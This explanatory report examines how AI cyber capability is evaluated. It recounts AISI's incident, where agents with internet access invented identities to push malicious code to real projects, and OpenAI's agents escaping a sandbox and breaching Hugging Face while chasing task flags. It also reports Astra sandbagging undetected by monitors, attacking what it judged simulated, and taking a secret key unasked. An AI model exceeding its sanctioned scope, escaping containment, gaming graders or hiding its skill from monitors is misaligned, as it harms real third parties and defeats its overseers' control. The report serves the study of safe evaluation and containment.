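AI models sometimes refuse to help defenders. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff first turned to Anthropic's models. The models refused much of the work on safety grounds, so the staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An evaluator who simulates defenders therefore has to decide which models the defenders may use, and with which safeguards.

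Active defenders also make tests more expensive and harder to compare, since the results depend on the defenders' skill, as Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge. If one agent faces an alert team and another faces a tired one, comparing their scores reveals little. Software defenders would be easier to keep constant. With human defenders, an evaluator could at least get a reference point by having human attackers of known ability take on the same team.

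No defender responded to intrusions in The Last Ones, Cooling Tower or Zero Energy, so the evidence about how agents fare against one is indirect. The more advanced alerting system in AISI's cloud exercise and GPT-6 Astra's weaker scores on Irregular's stealth tasks suggest that a competent defender would stop some attacks, but they don't show how many.

Speed should matter more when defenders are watching. Suppose they have a 5% chance of noticing an intruder in each hour. An intruder who needed 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, would go unnoticed 45% of the time (0.95^15.4). One who needed GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours would go unnoticed only 11% of the time. Including defenders in the test might therefore reveal a difference between the two models, even though their completion rates are identical.

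The chance of detection would vary, because some steps are easier to detect than others and an agent that knows about the defenders might slow down to avoid them. An evaluator should therefore record when the defenders first noticed the agent, what they did about it and how far the agent had got by then.

### The evaluator's own monitoring

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

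Cyber tests are hard to monitor because the agent is supposed to attack things. The evaluator wants it to break into simulated servers, but breaking into a real one may be a crime, so the monitor needs an exact list of the targets in scope. A monitor that checks actions one at a time can also miss harm that results from combining them.

### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the evaluation compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems.

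On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

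Staff then went through all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert review, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure a project's maintainer to accept the malicious code. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases human vigilance had prevented it, and no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

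Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. Later agents also found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left online, so the runs weren't independent. Sperisen and colleagues saw something similar when one model saved time by building on another's progress against the same target. Evaluators can normally prevent this by resetting the environment between runs, but they can't reset the public internet.

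AISI contained the incident quickly after the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun about three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

The causes are less clear. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but some agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people, because AISI hadn't thought this instruction necessary. AISI also couldn't establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

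None of this was an escape, because AISI had allowed the internet access and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's systems.

### AISI's changes

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had finished the first phase of its security work, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most evaluations. It had made the changes it promised in August to internet access, monitoring and test design.

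In August, AISI planned to stop granting internet access by default in its cyber ranges. Staff would have to justify access for each evaluation and limit it with detailed network controls, which AISI already used in all its other evaluations. Removing internet access makes a test somewhat less realistic, since real attackers can look things up and download tools. The loss seems tolerable, as GPT-6.2 Astra later completed Zero Energy every time without internet access.

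New monitoring covers each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the evaluation's scope. Blocking an action can affect the agent's score, so evaluators should decide beforehand whether to end the run, let it continue or exclude it from the results.

The third change is to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions and to limit in advance what it could do. In a follow-up on 23 October, AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. AISI also added checks that each task is correctly described and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

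### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped while the company was running ExploitGym on several models with reduced safeguards. The main model involved was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet, but they combined several previously unknown weaknesses to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for solutions to their tasks.

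According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

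According to Forlini, Hugging Face dates the attack to 9–13 July. The company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise an alert until 19 July, and its staff linked it to the attack a day later. The agents had taken about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face. Most failed, but together they gradually opened a way in.

Most of the agents already had the flag for their task, but they kept going because they had read that ExploitGym also checks how an agent obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the agents gained nothing by continuing.

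Apparently impossible tasks also played a part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Tests without a planted path may also have no solution, and an agent that finds nothing inside the boundary may start looking outside it. One remedy is to accept a report from the agent that it has found no route. OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

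OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and a June alert didn't stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the staff who handled it didn't know how significant their colleagues' earlier observations were. They repaired the affected system, and the cyber evaluations resumed.

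OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be a little optimistic, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident.

The company has since announced:

- more isolated sandboxes, and network controls meant to hold even if an agent breaks one part
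- compulsory monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol
- clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve restarting it
- a rule that staff pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it planned to release. The 30-minute rule may be one of the more useful measures, because an unexplained alert now leads to a pause by default.

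### New capability or poor isolation

People disagree about whether such incidents show that agents have become harder to contain or that evaluators contained them badly. Green (2026), a cryptographer who usually avoids working on AI, tries to judge between these views in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and some of the details support that description. The company had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws they couldn't have read about. They also kept going for days and divided the work among themselves. AISI's incident supports the same view. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had never seen behaviour like this, which suggests that the models had changed more than the precautions. But AISI was still auditing past evaluations and may have missed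 earlier cases.

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, adds that people's ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI's capabilities. If that is right, stronger sandboxes won't be enough, because an evaluator can't contain behaviour that nobody notices.

The opposing case is that ordinary security practice would have prevented most of this. Martin, a former head of the NCSC, points out that AISI ran its test the week after OpenAI's disclosure, and argues that AISI would have avoided its own incident if it had tightened its controls straight away. Security practitioners quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also want clearer industry-wide standards and controls.

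OpenAI found that its staff had seen a warning about six weeks before the attack, and that the company hadn't applied the protections it gives its customers. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

Other tests had simpler failures of isolation. OpenAI reports that its models reached the public internet during capture-the-flag tests at Irregular, which had intended to keep them offline. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* identifies Irregular as the outside tester in incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

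A publicity stunt to show off powerful models seems unlikely, because AISI has no model to sell and Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. Some commentators suspected one, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. After the disclosures, OpenAI received a letter from 15 state attorneys general and a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, CyberScoop reports.

The two serious explanations are compatible, since either a less capable agent or a better environment might have prevented the harm. AISI's incident is mainly evidence about what the agents were inclined to do, because they had internet access from the start and didn't have to break out. Better controls alone would probably have prevented it.

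The Hugging Face incident is much stronger evidence of ability, because the agents had to combine several unknown flaws to cross a real boundary. OpenAI's slow response does more to explain how far the attack went than how the agents could carry it out. However, it isn't clear that the flaws were all minor. OpenAI's account gives no severity ratings, and some of the flaws gave the agents administrator rights, which few analysts would call minor.

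Evaluators still have no common rules for this kind of testing. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for urgent discussion of standards for internet access in pre-release tests. Anthropic now requires its outside testers to use hardened sandboxes with no internet access, according to ITPro. That rule would have prevented AISI's incident, but it may not be enough, since OpenAI had also meant to keep its agents offline.

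## From a test result to a judgement of risk

Developers use cyber tests to decide whether to release a model and how to restrict it. Government agencies use the same results to advise organisations that an attacker with such a model might target. A completion rate alone isn't enough for either purpose, because the danger also depends on who can use the model, what it does without being asked and how well its targets defend themselves. GPT-6 Astra is a good example because OpenAI, Irregular and AISI all tested it and published their conclusions.

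### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023 and which links a model's abilities to the protections it needs. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the next level, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions. One concerns zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about:

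| Wording | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| "identify and develop" | The agent finds the flaw itself and then exploits it |
| "functional zero-day exploits" | The exploit works on a running copy, and nobody had reported the flaw |
| "of all severity levels" | An analyst has rated each flaw |
| "in many" | The agent succeeds on a range of different targets |
| "hardened real-world critical systems" | The targets are products that important services rely on, with their usual defences on |
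| "without human intervention" | Logs show that nobody gave the agent ideas or direction |

The other condition concerns whole attacks:

| Wording | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| "devise and execute" | The agent makes the plan and carries it out |
| "end-to-end novel strategies" | It gets from its starting position to the final goal by a route it couldn't have copied |
| "against hardened targets" | The target has the defences a careful owner would use |
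| "given only a high level desired goal" | The instructions name the outcome and give no hints |

ExploitGym and ExploitBench can't establish the zero-day condition, because they give the agent a known flaw. OpenAI's tests on a browser and an operating system come much closer, but some of the condition's wording is unclear. It gives no number for "many", and "all severity levels" could mean that the model can exploit even the worst flaws or that it can also use minor ones. On the second reading, the threshold covers part of what a test of chaining would measure, but OpenAI hasn't published severity ratings for the flaws Astra used.

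The condition about whole attacks is closer to chaining, since a whole attack usually has to link several steps. A realistic simulated network can provide evidence, because the condition doesn't require a real-world target. But an agent could meet the condition by exploiting one serious flaw in an original way.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the rating by saying that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This explanation matches the zero-day condition and doesn't mention severity, which suggests OpenAI based the rating mainly on Astra's ability to find and exploit flaws.

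### From a warning to a rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It had come to this view the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

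"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker claim than "has reached", but OpenAI was sensible to act on it. OpenAI would have lost some time if the alarm had been false, but waiting for certainty would have left people and programs inside the company using a possibly Critical model under weaker controls, a few weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, citing its benchmark scores and the exploits described in the previous sections. It released the model two days later. A Critical rating doesn't block a release, but it requires stronger safeguards first. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough. Both relied on an internal report, but OpenAI has published only a summary of it, so outsiders can check the evidence of Astra's ability more easily than the decision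 to release it.

The summary describes the worst cases OpenAI was trying to prevent, which are an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack that disrupts critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, OpenAI considered whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needs, including for linking steps together. The summary also warns that a user could cause harm by combining requests that are each allowed, spread across several sessions or accounts. A safeguard that judges every request separately could miss this, much as severity ratings for individual flaws can miss the risk of combining them.

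Irregular's assessment supports part of the rating. Its FrontierCyber challenges use current commercial products with no planted flaws, and Astra found previously unknown flaws in several of them. One flaw let an app with permission only to read a phone's text messages change or delete them. Another let anyone read and alter data in a widely used cloud database without logging in. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all seven at the highest level, "Elite", and none of its successful attacks was on a fully hardened target. Both of OpenAI's conditions mention hardened targets, so Irregular's results alone wouldn't justify a Critical rating.

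AISI's December results fit the condition about whole attacks better. In Zero Energy, the agents received only a goal, did original research and completed the attack. AISI said that this supported a Critical rating for both Astra models. GPT-6 Astra had been rated and released three months earlier, so AISI's published result could only confirm that decision. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Constantin dates AISI's tests to 10–13 November and says that they used a version OpenAI hadn't yet released. OpenAI could therefore have learned the outcome before the launch.

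### Two meanings of "hardened"

Irregular and AISI tested different things. GPT-6 Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target in Irregular's tests, but it completed AISI's hardened network in all 11 runs that finished.

| | Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Individual software and hardware products | A simulated company network |
| Meaning of "hardened" | Not defined, but probably a product with all its normal defences on | A network designed and reviewed by specialists to follow good security practice |
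| Known gaps | At least one target had a major defence turned off | One Windows protection was off, nobody responded to intrusions, and the router had an error |
| GPT-6 Astra's result | No success on a fully hardened target | Success in every completed run |

Irregular doesn't explain what "fully hardened" means, but one of its examples suggests a meaning. Astra used a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine to run its own code while the browser's sandbox was off. Irregular notes that to compromise the browser as people normally use it, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. A fully hardened browser would presumably have had the sandbox on.

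An intruder can get through a network by finding a neglected machine, a reused password or a service with too few checks on requests from other systems, without defeating the network's best-protected product. In the three-flaw example, the agent would still get through even if the directory, the login service and the file store were all well-made products with no serious flaws. The two results are therefore compatible. Irregular also might not have called AISI's network fully hardened, given the protection that AISI had to turn off.

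The number of tests and the time allowed may also have contributed. Irregular doesn't say how many of its targets were fully hardened. If we treat the seven Elite challenges as a random sample of very hard targets, seven failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 35%, using the Wilson interval. Irregular also doesn't report its time limits, whereas a typical GPT-6 Astra run in Zero Energy lasted almost two days.

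OpenAI's successes against a browser and an operating system are harder to reconcile with Irregular's results, because both companies tested individual products. Astra had web access and helper agents in OpenAI's tests, which may explain some of the difference. Evaluators could prevent much of this confusion by listing which defences they left on and which they turned off.

### What disabled safeguards leave out

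Evaluators disable safeguards so that they don't mistake a refusal for a lack of skill. A score with safeguards on would also go out of date as soon as someone found a way around the refusals. But AISI warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, with safeguards on.

OpenAI's system card suggests how large the difference can be. The ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, while the version offered through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for approved defensive security work, completed 92%. On tasks that simulated an attack on behalf of a system's owner, the rates were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI also uses a separate monitor to block the development of chained exploits for anyone outside its trusted access programme. A member of the public who asked Astra to attack a network like Zero Energy would probably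 make little progress.

These tasks measure how the model handles ordinary requests, but a determined attacker will try to trick it. In OpenAI's tests of known tricks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker would have an 83% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts (1 − 0.915²⁰). Completing an attack takes much more than one harmful answer, and OpenAI has other monitors that can block the answer or lead to a ban, although they have more chances to fail when an attack takes many steps.

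Results from tests without safeguards apply more directly to cases where the model runs without them. A thief who stole the model could run it without OpenAI's monitors. A developer's own tests may also run without them, as in the Hugging Face incident.

### Why a result can be too low

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since an agent might perform better with improved software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it. An agent may fail because its software loses track of earlier discoveries or its budget runs out, and an attacker can fix both problems without improving the model.

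Human help is probably the most important of these for judging misuse. OpenAI didn't allow it in the browser and operating-system tests, which was right for a threshold that requires the model to work without human intervention, but real attackers can help their agents. OpenAI points out that in most current research of this kind, a person directs the agent, suggests where to look and keeps it away from dead ends. Dealing with dead ends was one of the agents' main weaknesses in AgentCyberRange, so even occasional advice might have raised their scores considerably.

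An evaluator could measure this effect by giving skilled attackers the same target with and without the agent and comparing how far they get. AISI didn't do this for Zero Energy, so its results provide little evidence about the danger from an expert who uses Astra as an assistant, which may be greater than the danger from Astra alone.

The test result is a "floor" only for the model's ability in the environment AISI built, not for its success rate against real companies. It can underestimate what the model could do with better tools and overestimate how often it would succeed against a company whose staff are watching for attacks.

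### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7% of samples at the very high setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of bad behaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model so often showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it.

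Awareness of being tested matters less when an agent passes a test of ability, because it can't recover the administrator's password data in Zero Energy by pretending to be skilled. It could still fail on purpose, though. OpenAI found that Astra can deliberately do badly in an evaluation without its monitors noticing, mostly in tests where OpenAI had told it to evade the monitors. Nothing in the published cyber results suggests that Astra did this. But if models become able to hide their skill, a low score will be weaker evidence that a model is safe to release.

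Awareness can also raise a score, since an agent that expects a test to have a solution may keep looking for one.

### Ability and inclination in Astra's tests

Zero Energy was a test of ability, because AISI told the agents to take over the network. OpenAI and AISI each tested Astra's inclination separately.

OpenAI took the hardest tasks in ExploitGym and placed a vulnerable service next to the assigned target. The agent could steal the flag through this service but had no permission to attack it. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the service in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried. Some of this apparent improvement may have come from Astra suspecting a test, because in its reasoning during these runs it often considered whether the task was deliberately impossible.

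AISI got a different result after its incident in July. It put Astra in simulations of difficult cyber evaluations where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models generated the response to every action, so nothing real was at risk. Astra sometimes created false identities and tried to slip malicious code into open-source projects outside its task. OpenAI reports that it did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a higher figure, which may come from follow-up experiments that AISI was already running when OpenAI published these results.

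Astra often considered that these environments might be simulated, and sometimes noticed inaccuracies in them. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that its targets were fake, 12% would be an overestimate of the danger. AISI is cautious about this explanation because, in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting against it. An agent that attacks whatever it believes to be fake could therefore attack real targets by mistake.

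For ordinary work, the best evidence comes from OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents. OpenAI simulated the next part of each task with Astra and had an AI monitor look for serious misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 34 cases (0.063%), compared with 73 for Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking, which did not require exploiting a security flaw. The rate is low, but a million such tasks would produce about 630 flags.

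Multiplying any of these rates by Astra's 100% success rate on Zero Energy would not give a valid estimate of how often Astra would take over a network unasked, because the tests put the agent in different situations. An agent that misuses one key to finish a job faster may have no tendency to spend two days attacking its employer.

### The NCSC's response

On the day AISI published its results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which tells all organisations that progress in AI has changed the risks they face. According to KBY Technologies, it also warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today.

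The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of two sets of official security standards, Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework. It expects defenders could detect most such attacks, though detection helps only if they respond in time. Nobody tested this in Zero Energy, so the judgement is based on the NCSC's wider experience.

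The NCSC says that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and sets three priorities:

- Disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, and repair flaws in the rest within hours.
- Replace or remove old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor.
- Strengthen everything else, for example with better login security, tested backups and practice in responding to attacks.

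The first two priorities concern breaking in from outside. The Zero Energy evidence is weakest here, because the router error let the agents skip that stage. The NCSC had other reasons for the advice. A week earlier, it had reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, all of them using familiar weaknesses, according to Alexander Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The third priority is the most relevant to an agent already inside a network and looking for flaws to combine.

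The NCSC acknowledges that none of this advice is new, but organisations may have less time to follow it than they expect. AISI's work suggests that open models, which anyone can download, are four to six months behind the best closed ones. The NCSC therefore expects open models to reach similar cyber ability during 2027. People who run an open model on their own machines can remove its refusals and run it without monitoring, so a test with safeguards disabled would then be a fairly good guide to what the public can use.
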